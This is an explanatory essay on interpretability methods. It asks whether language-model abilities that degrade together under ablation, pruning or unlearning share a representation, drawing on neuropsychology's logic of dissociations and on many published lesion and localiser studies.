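# Do Features That Degrade Together Under Ablation or Unlearning Share an Internal Representation?

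## What it means for abilities to degrade together, and what could explain it

Researchers often study artificial neural networks by disabling part of a trained network, or training it further so that it loses some piece of knowledge, and then testing what else has got worse. Two abilities *co-degrade* when both get worse under the same intervention. Many researchers conclude that abilities that co-degrade shared a representation inside the network. Both the method and the inference come from neurology, where physicians have long used patients' lost abilities to infer how the healthy brain is organised.

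One experiment on language models (networks that learn to predict the next word of a text) shows how the step can go wrong. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, looked for the parts of such models that support theory of mind, the ability to work out what somebody else believes. A typical test item describes a bag of popcorn with "chocolate" on the label and asks what a person who has read only the label thinks is inside. The team estimated how much the error on such items would grow if each number stored in the model changed, struck out the numbers that mattered for ordinary text as well, and overwrote the rest with an average value. In Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta, this touched at most three stored numbers in every hundred thousand. The average theory-of-mind score fell from 61.69 to 49.00, while random damage had no such effect. (The team tried a range of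 sizes for the damage and reported the one that hurt most, so the drop is a worst case.)

The damaged models also got worse at repeating a passage word for word, and most of them lost accuracy on MMLU, a general exam in 57 subjects. Wu and colleagues traced the damage to the mechanism these models use to track each word's position in the text, rather than to a representation shared by reasoning about beliefs, copying text and answering exam questions. Nearly everything a language model does depends on word order, so damage to this mechanism can impair all three. Jamba, a model without that mechanism, scored slightly higher after the same treatment (61.81 before, 63.44 after). That fits their account, though Jamba's architecture differs from the others in more than how it handles position.

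### The vocabulary

A network's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes while turning an input into an output, so they vary with the input, but the weights don't. A *neuron* is a place in the network that holds one activation. Language models pass text through a stack of layers, and at each layer the activations for a given word form a list, or vector, **h**, often with thousands of entries.

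A *feature* is a property of the input or task that the network represents, such as a noun being plural or a passage being in French. Researchers often model a feature as a direction **v** in the space of activations, and measure its strength on an input by the dot product **v**·**h**, where **h** is the activation vector for that input. A network can represent more features than its activation vectors have entries if the features' directions overlap slightly. This is called *superposition*, and it causes some interference between features.

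*Ablation* means removing or overwriting chosen neurons, directions or weights to see what stops working. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, more specific body of data, which changes the weights. *Unlearning* is further training meant to make a model lose chosen knowledge, the *forget set*, while keeping the rest, the *retain set*. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) used Wikipedia's biology articles as the forget set and articles on history, geography and other distant subjects as the retain set. In any of these experiments, the *source* is the ability whose units the researcher damages, and the *target* is the ability the researcher then tests. In the Llama experiment, theory of mind was the source and copying text was one of the targets.

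### Three things "shared" can mean

Wybitul and colleagues define the entanglement of two bodies of knowledge as the degree to which they share structure in the network, where structure means "representations, processing pathways, or parameters". These are three different kinds of sharing, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

Sharing can mean that two abilities depend on the same weights. *Catastrophic interference*, in which a network that learns something new may overwrite what it knew, is usually explained this way. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) applies the idea to unlearning. Before unlearning, models recalled a fact more easily the more strongly it connected to other facts. After unlearning by gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on the forget set, the relation reversed in all eight combinations of model and domain, and the best-connected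 facts were the least likely to survive. The proposed explanation is that a well-connected fact depends on parameters that many other forget-set facts also use, so the training changes those parameters repeatedly. The correlation is consistent with this explanation but doesn't identify the parameters. Also, nearly every weight in an ordinary language model takes part in processing nearly every word, so saying that two abilities use the same weights is uninformative until someone measures how much each ability depends on which weights.

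A narrower claim is that two abilities use the same neurons or the same direction. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) identified the units (entries of the activation vectors) that respond most to each of 67 points of English grammar in seven models. Different kinds of agreement (a verb with its subject, a determiner with its noun, a pronoun with what it refers to) shared 15 to 23 per cent of their top units, compared with 6 to 8 per cent for agreement and other grammar. Ablating the top units for one grammatical point lowered accuracy on that point by 7.61 per cent on average, compared with 1.68 per cent for random units. The units therefore matter for the grammatical point used to select them, but the case that two kinds of agreement share them rests on the overlap count, and the authors call their analyses "primarily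 correlational".

Overlap counts can also be misleading because of how ties are ordered. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) builds up lesions from a ranking of attention heads, the components that move information between words. Heads whose removal changes nothing tie in the ranking and stay in layer order. Two large enough lesions therefore add the same tied heads in the same order, which increases their overlap even though neither ability uses those heads.

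Two features can also degrade together when a neuron is ablated but not when a direction is. In a network with two neurons, feature A could be the direction (1, 1) and feature B the direction (1, −1). Both features use both neurons, so silencing either neuron halves both signals. But because the directions are perpendicular, removing (1, 1) eliminates A and leaves B unchanged. The distinction matters in trained networks too. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that representations in these networks are generally not carried by a single neuron or even a set of neurons, because the match between the network and the algorithm it carries out often appears only after a rotation of the activation space.

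Finally, sharing can mean that two abilities use the same step of computation. *Weight Patching* (2026) compared six instruction-following tasks and found a stable division of labour, with attention heads doing most of the routing and neurons most of the storage and execution. Yet the tasks did not reuse one common set of parts. When the experimenters restored 2,000 neurons they had located for one task, that task usually recovered the most. Two abilities can therefore rely on the same *kind* of step in different parts of the model, and damaging the parts used by one will then spare the other. This means co-degradation can only be evidence that both abilities depend on the same parts.

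### When a state counts as a representation

Even if two abilities are confirmed to depend on the same part of a network, that part need not be a representation. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three conditions for representation in 2023, and Millière and Buckner present them as the mainstream view in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024). A pattern of activations represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the network uses that information in its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the feature.

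Researchers usually test for information about a feature by training a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the feature off the activations. Millière and Buckner explain why a successful probe does not show that the model represents the feature. If someone threw block letters into a pond, a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word. *Use and usability* (2026) makes the same point about brains, arguing that a pattern in one area that cannot reach any other area has no role in producing behaviour, so there is no good reason to call it a representation. To establish that a model uses the information, researchers have to intervene on the model.

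The condition about error helps explain a network's mistakes. Suppose a network nearly carries out some algorithm but treats two inputs as the same when the algorithm distinguishes them, and then gives the wrong answer. Saying that it misrepresents one input as the other helps explain why the answer is wrong. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops this condition from the list. It also objects to Harding's practice of tying each representation to a particular task, because this makes claims about representation less general.

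If a state represents a feature only relative to a task, then showing that two abilities share a representation requires showing that each ability uses it. Ablation is well suited to showing use, but it provides much less evidence about what information the state carried. The weights that Wu and colleagues overwrote were certainly in use during theory-of-mind questions. By their account, those weights helped carry information about word position, which a test that looked only at which scores fell would not have revealed.

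### What neurologists learned about deficits that come together

Suppose an injury leaves a patient unable to do A. If the patient can't do B either, the deficits are *associated*. If the patient can still do B, there is a *single dissociation*. In 1955 the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term *double dissociation* for cases where one injury harms A but spares B and another harms B but spares A. The classic example dates from the nineteenth century. Paul Broca's patients could hardly speak but understood what they heard, while Carl Wernicke's spoke fluently but did not understand. Tim Shallice's *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure* (1988) became a standard work on what researchers can infer from such patterns.

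A single dissociation may only show that A is harder than B, since mild damage to something both abilities need could show up first in the harder one. A double dissociation rules out this explanation, and *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* contains a short proof of why, which can be applied to injuries. Suppose the scores on A and B both rise with a single quantity *q*, the amount of some common resource that is left. Both scores must then be lower after whichever injury leaves less of *q*. A single *q* therefore can't produce a double dissociation, in which A is lower after the first injury and B is lower after the second.

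An association offers no such proof, because it could result from damage to one shared resource or from damage to two separate resources at the same time. This is the main reason neuropsychologists trust dissociations more, and *Developmental cognitive genetics* reports that associations are "often seen as theoretically uninformative". In an example from the same article, children with specific language impairment tend to have trouble both with grammar and with holding speech sounds in short-term memory. Twin studies found that both problems are heritable, but different genes appear to be involved in each.

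Gerstmann's syndrome, which neurologists have argued about since the 1920s, is the clearest case of the dispute. Its four symptoms seem unrelated: trouble with arithmetic, trouble with writing, confusion of left and right, and inability to tell one's fingers apart. For decades researchers looked for a *Grundstörung*, one underlying disturbance that would account for all four, but *A connectivity model of the anatomic substrates underlying Gerstmann syndrome* reports that they had little success in producing a unified model. *Gerstmann's Syndrome and Limb Apraxia* sets out explanations that don't require a shared disturbance. Patients often show only three of the four symptoms, or have other deficits besides, and the four may occur together by coincidence or because the networks behind them lie close together in the brain, where one stroke can damage them all regardless of their function.

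A strong association across a group can also conceal a double dissociation between individuals. *Wernicke's functional neuroanatomy model of language turns 150* discusses 30 patients with damage to a tract of fibres that links language areas. Across the group, scores for naming pictures and repeating words had a correlation of 0.73. Yet one patient named 95 per cent of the pictures and repeated only 60 per cent of the words, while another named 28 per cent of the pictures and repeated every word correctly.

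Dissociations are still fallible evidence. The proof above excludes only the case in which both scores depend on *q* alone. If A depends on *q* and *r*, and B on *q* and *s*, the two can dissociate even though they share *q*. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* notes a long-running criticism that the method presupposes a mind made of modules. Plaut and Shallice showed in 1993 that graded damage to a small simulated network can yield crossed deficits without separate modules, a result mentioned in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026). Not everyone accepts the low standing of associations, either. *On the use of Different Methodologies in Cognitive Neuropsychology* concedes that the field may have neglected them and argues that both associations and dissociations can inform a theory.

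Researchers can damage the same network thousands of times, restore it exactly after each trial, and choose neurons individually. By contrast, a stroke damages whatever tissue the blocked artery supplied, so a patient can lose separate abilities because they depend on neighbouring tissue. Choosing individual neurons avoids much of this problem, but features can still degrade together because their directions overlap or because a training step changes millions of weights at once.

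### Six explanations for one result

When damage aimed at A also harms B, at least six things could have happened.

- A and B use one unit, whether a set of weights, a set of neurons or a direction, and the damage hit it.
- A and B have separate units but depend on a common earlier step, such as the handling of word position in the Llama experiment.
- A and B come together only at a common output gate, as in *A Neural Model for Word Repetition* (2025), where silencing one neuron pushed errors up to 80 per cent for real and invented words alike because the network stopped speaking too soon.
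- A and B have separate units and one broad intervention hit both, which *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) expects whenever a training step aimed at one person or thing shifts the representations of others that point in similar directions.
- The damage made the network worse at everything, a possibility that *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) admits its own controls reduce but do not eliminate.
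- The tests for A and B overlap, as happened in *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), which withdrew a statistic linking reading to writing because the two scores had a term in common.

Several of these explanations can be true at once. The evidence may favour different ones in different cases of co-degradation, and in different parts of a single study.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) is a good test because it makes the comparison with the brain explicit. The researchers took 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. In six large models, they found the 0.1 per cent of neurons that mattered most to each task, then overwrote those neurons while the model attempted the other tasks. Accuracy fell by 25.9 per cent on average when the overwritten neurons belonged to a task in the same domain,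 and by 2.5 per cent when they belonged to a task in a different one. The gap in percentage points was widest for formal reasoning (32.0 against 3.0) and narrowest for social reasoning (7.9 against 2.0). The proportional gap was largest for language, where overwriting the neurons lowered accuracy by 20.4 per cent on other language tasks and by less than 0.5 per cent on everything else.

The small losses across domains make general damage an unlikely explanation. The pattern also holds in both directions, and these double dissociations are firmer evidence that the domains are largely separate than associations would be. The claim that tasks *within* a domain share neurons is based on associations and on a direct count, in which the top neurons overlapped by 12.9 per cent within domains and 3.0 per cent across them. Because the whole source set was overwritten, the experiment cannot show whether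 the overlapping neurons caused the losses. Some of the tasks are also very similar, since the formal domain includes the same kinds of sum written in digits and in words. Han and colleagues checked whether shared vocabulary could explain the grouping by testing GPT-2, an older model that could not solve the reasoning tasks. GPT-2 separated language from the rest but not the three kinds of reasoning from each other, so vocabulary alone probably does not explain the separation among those three. A shared earlier step within each domain would still fit these numbers about as well as a shared representation.

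## Choosing what to damage and how

How much a target degrades depends on which units the researcher damages and what the researcher replaces them with. These choices also determine whether the result is evidence about shared neurons, directions or weights.

### Overwriting neurons

To ablate a neuron, researchers usually run the network as normal but replace the neuron's activation *a*(*x*) on input *x* with another number. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) compared several replacements on GPT-2 small. In their test sentences, Mary and John go to a store, Mary gives an apple to somebody, and the model should supply "John". They ablated one component at a time (an attention head, or a feed-forward block, which processes each word separately) and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The last column of the table gives the median change across components.

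| Method | What replaces *a*(*x*) | Damage under optimal ablation, as a share of damage under this method |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 11.1% |
| Mean | the average of *a* over the task's inputs | 33.0% |
| Resample | *a*(*x*′), where *x*′ is another input drawn at random | 17.7% |
| Counterfactual | *a*(*x*\*), where *x*\* is *x* with the relevant detail changed | 88.9% |
| Optimal | the constant that does the least damage on average | 100% |

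Replacing a neuron's activation can do harm in two ways. *Deletion* removes information about the input that later layers needed. *Spoofing* inserts false information, so later layers process the input as if it were a different one or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Only the harm from deletion measures how much the network depended on the neuron.

Optimal ablation minimises spoofing by fixing the neuron at the constant *a* that gives the lowest expected loss E[L(M(*X*; *a*), M(*X*))], where M(*X*) is the original model's prediction, M(*X*; *a*) is its prediction with the neuron fixed at *a*, and L measures the gap between them. No replacement that ignores the input can give a lower expected loss, because the expected loss of a random replacement is an average of the losses from different constants, and an average can't be lower than its lowest member. Any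 extra damage from zero, mean or resample ablation must therefore be spoofing. For the median component, this extra damage was about 89 per cent of the damage from zeroing.

Spoofing matters for co-degradation because it can harm a target that never used the neuron. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that zeroing an irrelevant component can push later, relevant ones outside their usual range, because every component of a language model reads from and writes to one running vector, the *residual stream*. Zero ablation is therefore likely to exaggerate sharing. Mean ablation is gentler, but a mean computed on the source's inputs may be an unusual value on the target's. The most cautious option is an optimal constant fitted to the target, which measures how well the target could perform without the neuron. This requires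 a small training run for each component. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate the parts of a model behind a task, starts from the mean and adjusts it for up to 1,000 steps.

Counterfactual ablation comes close to the optimal result, but researchers need a suitable altered input for every test item, and for some tasks they can't construct one. It also preserves whatever the original and altered inputs share, so it may understate a neuron's importance. Han and colleagues used it for their 46 tasks and got similar results with zero and mean ablation, so their findings don't depend much on the type of ablation.

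### Removing a direction or an SAE latent

All of these methods test for shared neurons. To test for a shared direction, researchers subtract the part of the activation vector that lies along it:

**h**′ = **h** − (**u**·**h**)**u**,

where **u** is the direction, scaled to length 1. In the earlier two-neuron example, A lay along (1, 1) and B along (1, −1). If **h** = (3, 1), the part along A's direction is (2, 2), and subtracting it leaves (1, −1), which lies entirely along B.

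Directions in real networks are rarely exactly perpendicular. Suppose the target's feature lies along **v**, also of length 1, and **u**·**v** = *c*. If **h** = *a***u** + *b***v**, then after the subtraction **v**·**h**′ = *b*(1 − *c*²). An overlap of *c* = 0.1 removes 1 per cent of the target feature's strength, and an overlap of 0.5 removes 25 per cent. Researchers can calculate this loss in advance. If the target falls much further than calculated, it probably depends on **u** itself, directly or through a later step. If it falls by about the calculated amount, superposition is enough to explain the drop.

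Subtracting the component of **h** along **u** is a form of zero ablation, so it can also cause spoofing. Adding back the average value of **u**·**h** along **u** turns it into mean ablation.

Researchers who don't know which directions to remove often look for them with a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), an auxiliary network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

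**h** ≈ **b** + Σ *f*ᵢ(**h**)**d**ᵢ.

Each unit of the SAE, or *latent*, has a direction **d**ᵢ and a strength *f*ᵢ that is zero on most inputs. Suppressing latent *j* gives **h**′ = **h** − *f*ⱼ(**h**)**d**ⱼ. This is narrower than projection because it leaves **h** unchanged when the latent is off and keeps what other latents contribute along the same direction.

*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) tests how suppressing groups of latents found for one task affects performance on others. Suppressing the groups for facts about countries left accuracy at or near 100 per cent in most cases, even on facts about other countries. Translation accuracy fell slightly, possibly because some information about a country overlaps with information about its language. Suppressing the groups for changing the form of verbs lowered accuracy on every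 task, in the worst cases to between 62 and 73 per cent. The paper concludes that the verb groups are less specific. The drop could mean that all the tasks share these latents, or that suppressing them damages the model in general.

### Changing the weights

Setting a weight to zero tests for shared weights. The change applies to every word of every input, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a position in the text or a replacement activation. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, stress that pruning can show that a set of weights is necessary for a behaviour, but not that it is sufficient. When they kept only the weights they had identified and zeroed the rest, the model collapsed.

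A *low-rank edit* changes a whole weight matrix in a restricted way:

*W*′ = *W* + (α/*r*)*BA*,

where *A* has only *r* rows, *B* has only *r* columns and α sets the size of the change. The edit reads *r* numbers from the layer's input and writes along *r* directions in its output, so it is closer to removing a few directions than to deleting individual weights. Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, trained such edits with *r* = 2 on Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta. The training pushed the model towards giving right and wrong answers equal probability, for instance "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and the same sentence with "is". A penalty on the edit's output for general text, the average of ‖(α/*r*)*BA***h**‖², protected the model's other abilities.

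Fu and colleagues then correlate the numbers in *A* and *B* across tasks and take a high correlation to suggest that two tasks overlap in the network. This is weak evidence. Many different pairs of *A* and *B* have the same product, so two edits with identical effects can look unrelated. Also, an edit that removes an ability shows only that a small change can disrupt it, and the disruption may occur somewhere other than where the network carried out the task.

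### Selective pruning of coding ability

A model has far too many units for researchers to test every combination, so they rank the units and damage the ones at the top. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, ranked neurons by how active they were on one body of text relative to another. Their goal was to remove a model's ability to write code and keep the rest. The score for neuron *n* was

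Score(*n*) = I(forget, *n*) / (I(retain, *n*) + ε),

where I is the neuron's average absolute activation over a sample of 100,000 next-word predictions and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The forget set was code from GitHub. The retain set was the Pile, a large general collection of text, with most of its code filtered out. At each step they deleted 2 per cent of the feed-forward neurons, starting with the highest scores, and then recalculated the scores. After 50 steps no feed-forward neurons remained.

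Pochinkov and Schoots pruned the neurons that mattered most for code in OPT-6.7B, a model from Meta. Accuracy at predicting code had fallen by around 35 per cent when accuracy on the Pile was down 5 per cent, and by about 80 per cent when accuracy on the Pile was down 20. They also ran the reverse experiment, pruning the neurons that mattered most for general text and keeping those for code. This too was selective, though the measure of importance that had worked best for removing code was no longer the best, and some versions that pruned attention neurons did worse than random deletion. Together, the two experiments show a double dissociation, so code isn't simply the more fragile ability.

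The amount of separation depended heavily on the model and the type of neuron pruned. In OPT-1.3B, the largest gap Pochinkov and Schoots recorded between the loss on code and the loss on the Pile was 59.6 points when they pruned feed-forward neurons and 28.4 when they pruned attention neurons. In Pythia-1.4B the gaps were almost equal, at 46.2 and 46.6. They suspect that *dropout*, which switches off random neurons during training, made the feed-forward neurons in OPT more specialised, since Pythia was trained without it. Python was also harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text.

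Next-word accuracy can't show what the pruned model lost. Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that pruning may have removed the ability to handle text laid out like code while leaving knowledge of programming in place. The ratio also failed to protect some vital neurons. When they used the method to make Llama 2 produce less toxic text, pruning another 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons could reduce the MMLU score to zero.

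Newer methods replace activity with an estimate of causal effect, since a neuron can be very active without influencing the answer. In *attribution patching*, researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in one detail and have different correct answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. Each neuron's score is

(*a*(*x*′) − *a*(*x*)) × ∂*m*/∂*a*,

where *m* measures the model's preference for one answer over the other and ∂*m*/∂*a* is the rate at which this preference changes with the neuron's activation. If the activation rises from 2 to 5 between the prompts and the rate is 0.1, the method predicts that swapping the activation would shift the preference by 0.3. The advantage is speed, because one set of calculations scores every neuron. But the prediction assumes a straight-line relationship, and Li and Janson warn that such estimates can be badly wrong in highly nonlinear models. Han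 and colleagues therefore checked their selections by ablation.

The corresponding score for a weight is *W* × ∂L/∂*W*, where L is the loss, or error, on the behaviour being studied. Setting the weight to zero changes it by −*W*, so the loss changes by roughly −*W* × ∂L/∂*W*. Removing a weight with a negative score would therefore make the model worse at the behaviour, while removing one with a positive score would make it better. Orgad and colleagues keep the sign so that they can prune only the weights that support the behaviour. Selections have also become much smaller. In their study of harmful responses, Orgad and colleagues pruned at most about one weight in 100,000.

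### The language network

Neuroscientists select brain areas to study with a *functional localiser*. To find a person's language areas, they compare brain activity while the person reads sentences with activity while the person reads strings of made-up words, and keep the areas that respond more to sentences. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) applied the same test to language models, using 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 strings of twelve non-words. The units were the entries of each layer's output vector, 131,072 in total for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The study ranked the units by how reliably each one was more active on sentences than on non-words, and ablated the top 1 per cent or less.

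The tests covered ten models and three sets of language tasks. The average score was 73.3 before ablation, 44.8 after ablating the top 1 per cent of language units and 70.9 after ablating the same number of random units. On BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers the grammatical sentence of a pair, several models fell almost to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Given the prompt "The quick brown fox", the damaged Mistral-7B repeated the word "fool". The effects of smaller lesions varied widely between models. Ablating 0.125 per cent of units lowered Gemma-2B's average from 69.7 to 45.4, but Llama-3.1-8B's only from 77.1 to 75.4.

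The method was much less successful for reasoning. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for units involved in demanding mental work by comparing activations on hard and easy sums, and for theory-of-mind units by comparing activations on ten stories about false beliefs and ten about outdated photographs or maps. Ablating the units for demanding work lowered Phi-3.5-Mini's score on a mathematics test from 40.3 to 32.1, while ablating random units did no harm. In Qwen2.5-3B, ablating the selected units lowered the score from 48.8 to 39.8, but ablating random units lowered it about as much, to 39.4.

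The theory-of-mind results for Phi-3.5-Mini show why an average can mislead. After ablation, the model's accuracy fell from 50.7 to 17.8 per cent on false-belief questions but rose from 86.4 to 98.5 per cent on true-belief questions. Random ablation had almost the same effect. The model seems to have shifted towards one kind of answer, which is different from losing the ability to reason about beliefs.

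A larger follow-up, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), tested 11 language models and 5 that also process images, and its results were more discouraging. Ablating the top 1 per cent of units did not hurt performance significantly more than the controls did. On one mathematics test, ablating the least active units did the most damage. On all three theory-of-mind tests, ablating the units selected for mathematics did more harm than ablating those selected for theory of mind.

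That last result does little to show that mathematics and theory of mind share units, because the localiser had failed to find units that mattered especially to either ability. Before interpreting any loss in a target, researchers need to show that the same damage hurts the source more than random damage does.

### How selection can build in the answer

Comparing two conditions cancels out the activity they share. A localiser does this by subtraction, and Jamaa and colleagues describe removing shared activity as its purpose. Attribution patching has the same effect. A neuron that helps the model recognise an addition problem may have the same activation on 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, in which case its attribution score is zero, however much the model depends on it. If arithmetic and reasoning about people both rely on neurons that help parse the question, comparisons between well-matched prompts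 will miss those neurons in both tasks, and the two abilities will appear more separate than they are.

This may explain an apparent conflict between two studies. AlKhamissi and colleagues concede that a model without its language units can't understand its input, and so can't do any task presented in words. Yet the language neurons that Han and colleagues ablated hardly affected other domains. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared sentences with gibberish, so their selection could include anything needed to read a sentence. Han and colleagues compared pairs such as "the key is" and "the keys are", which need mostly the same processing to read, so their selection leaves mainly the neurons that track a particular grammatical detail. AlKhamissi and colleagues also ablated entries of the vector leaving a layer, while Han and colleagues ablated feed-forward neurons. Each entry carries contributions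 from every earlier layer, so ablating one probably does broader damage than ablating one feed-forward neuron.

Matched prompts don't create separation wherever researchers use them, though, since the same pairs failed to separate the three kinds of reasoning in GPT-2.

Excluding units that matter for general tasks biases the results more directly. Orgad and colleagues take the weights most important for the behaviour they want to remove, then drop from that set any that are also among the most important for harmless tasks. The remaining weights are bound to be somewhat separate from those tasks, because the procedure has already discarded the ones most clearly shared. Pochinkov and Schoots's ratio has a milder version of the same bias. Tuning adds to the bias. Orgad and colleagues chose how many weights to drop by looking for the least harmful output at the highest general performance, and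 Fu and colleagues tuned their settings for a large loss on the target task together with high scores elsewhere. Other abilities survive in such studies partly because the researchers searched for damage that spares them.

Even so, exclusion doesn't always produce a clean separation. When Orgad and colleagues tried to remove factual knowledge with the same procedure, they couldn't separate it from the model's other abilities. Wu and colleagues made a similar exclusion in the theory-of-mind experiment, and copying still got worse. Exclusion protects the abilities that the general text measures, but others can still be damaged. A fair test of separation therefore needs targets unlike anything in the text used for exclusion, and ideally a second run without exclusion.

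The bias is reversed when the question is whether two particular abilities share something. If the weights selected for each ability still overlap after the researcher excludes those important for general text, the overlap is less likely to come from mechanisms common to all text.

An alternative is to keep the common units and label them. *Beyond Patching* (2026) ranks the attention heads and feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 small on 12 tasks. It calls a unit universal if it ranks near the top in most tasks, family-shared if its importance is concentrated in one group of related tasks, and task-specific if only one task depends on it. Intervening on the universal units affected all 12 tasks. A method that cancels or excludes general units could have missed all of them and made the tasks look more independent.

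Some overlap also exists before training. Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024), in *Modularity in Transformers*, used a ratio like the one in selective pruning to select neurons for different categories of image and text, in both trained networks and ones with random weights. The pattern of overlaps was similar in both, although training strengthened the overlap between some related categories, such as two groups of vehicles. Similar inputs activate similar neurons even in an untrained network, so researchers should subtract this baseline before treating an overlap as learned.

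The number of units ablated also matters. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues ablated the top 0.5 per cent of units for a point of grammar, the average effect was 5.34 per cent, compared with 0.97 per cent for random units. When they ablated 5 per cent of units, the effects were 15.17 per cent and 12.72 per cent. The larger ablation did almost three times as much damage, but most of that damage would have occurred with random units too.

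## Recording what falls together and grouping it into units

Suppose a researcher has chosen a set of units for each of several abilities. By damaging each set in turn and testing every ability each time, the researcher can fill in a *degradation table*, with sources as rows and targets as columns. Each cell is a drop in score:

D(*i*, *j*) = score on *j* in the intact network − score on *j* after damage to *i*'s units.

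Here is an invented example with two abilities, in percentage points of accuracy.

| Units damaged | Drop in A | Drop in B |
|---|---|---|
| A's units | 30 | 12 |
| B's units | 3 | 40 |

The diagonal cells, D(A, A) and D(B, B), show whether damaging the units chosen for an ability hurts that ability. If a diagonal cell is near zero, the researcher probably hasn't found the units the ability depends on, and the rest of the row means little. Large drops across a whole row suggest that the source's units do something every target needs, or that the damage was too broad. Large drops down a whole column suggest that almost any damage would harm that target.

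Raw drops are hard to compare across targets, because tests differ in difficulty and in how far a score can fall. A normalised table divides each cell by the diagonal cell in the same column:

N(*i*, *j*) = D(*i*, *j*) / D(*j*, *j*).

In the example, N(A, B) = 12/40 = 0.30 and N(B, A) = 3/30 = 0.10. Damaging A's units causes 30 per cent as much loss in B as damaging B's own units does, while damaging B's units causes only 10 per cent as much loss in A as damaging A's own.

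The asymmetry could mean that B needs something A's units supply, while A needs little from B's. For example, if A is addition and B is giving change in a shop, B requires addition, but A doesn't require knowing about shops. The asymmetry could also come from the cut-off used to select units. Suppose both abilities use the same neuron, which ranks 10th in importance for A and 500th for B. A researcher who damages the top 100 neurons for each ability will damage this neuron when targeting A but not when targeting B, so the sharing will look one-sided in the table even though both abilities use the neuron. A's set of units may also be larger than B's. Finally, the difference may be noise, since on a test of 100 questions the gap between 0.10 and 0.30 for A is only six answers.

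Normalisation is unreliable when D(*j*, *j*) is small, because a few more right or wrong answers can change the ratio a lot. Scores also have a floor. If A's test offers two choices and the intact network scores 80 per cent, guessing gives 50 per cent, so a drop of 30 points may only mean that the score has reached that floor.

### Five programming languages

Yin, Gu and Shen (2026), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, filled in such a table, including the diagonal, for C++, Java, Python, Go and JavaScript. They scored each neuron for each language by multiplying the size of its activation by the size of the loss's gradient with respect to that activation. A neuron counted as specific to a language if its score for that language was at least 1.5 times its next-highest score. They then set each language's neurons to zero and had the model write programs, with three attempts at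 each problem.

For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an Alibaba model specialised in code, dividing the drops by the diagonal gives these values:

| Neurons ablated | C++ | Java | Python | Go | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 1 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| Java | 0.13 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Python | 0.11 | 0.44 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Go | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 1 | 0.33 |
| JavaScript | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 1 |
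| *Drop from own neurons (points)* | 39.0 | 36.6 | 32.9 | 67.1 | 18.3 |

The largest off-diagonal value is 0.70, from C++ to JavaScript, but it is high in large part because the denominator, the drop in JavaScript from ablating its own neurons, is small. Ablating the C++ neurons lowered JavaScript performance by 12.8 points and Go performance by 12.2, but the normalised value for Go is only 0.18 because ablating Go's own neurons lowered its performance much more.

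The link from C++ to Java is more convincing. Removing the C++ neurons lowered the Java score by 18 points, while removing the same number of random neurons lowered it by less than one. Random removal accounts for all of the 0.44-point drop in Java after removing the Python neurons. Yin and colleagues attribute the link between C++ and Java to the C-style syntax the languages share. The effect is much weaker from Java to C++, and set size can't explain the difference, since the two sets contained 1,931 and 1,809 neurons. The selection rule may explain it, because a neuron that scores 3 for C++ and 2 for Java counts as a C++ neuron even though Java uses it too.

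In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating the Python neurons lowered the JavaScript score by 31.7 points, while ablating JavaScript's own neurons lowered it by only 17.7. Dividing the first drop by the second gives a normalised value of 1.79, compared with 0.07 in Qwen2.5-Coder. A value above 1 means that the neurons selected for JavaScript weren't the ones it depended on most. The difference between the models also means that two abilities found to share neurons in one model may not share them in another.

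Some cells were negative, meaning that ablation improved the score. Ablating Llama's Java neurons raised its JavaScript score from 40.9 to 45.7, and ablating its JavaScript neurons raised its Python score. Yin and colleagues suggest that JavaScript and Python may compete or inhibit each other, which would explain the Python gain. These gains could also be noise. The benchmark has 164 problems per language, so the JavaScript gain amounts to eight more solved problems, and zeroing 315 random neurons in the same model led to seven more solved problems in Java.

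An earlier attempt by Yin and colleagues shows why it matters to check the diagonal, meaning the effect of ablating a language's neurons on that same language. They selected neurons with LAPE, a method that looks for neurons whose activity is concentrated in a few languages. Ablating LAPE's "Python neurons" in Llama lowered the JavaScript score by 36.4 per cent of its original value but the Python score by only 7.7 per cent. Someone who had tested only JavaScript could have taken this as strong evidence that the two languages share neurons, when the method had failed to find neurons that mattered especially to Python.

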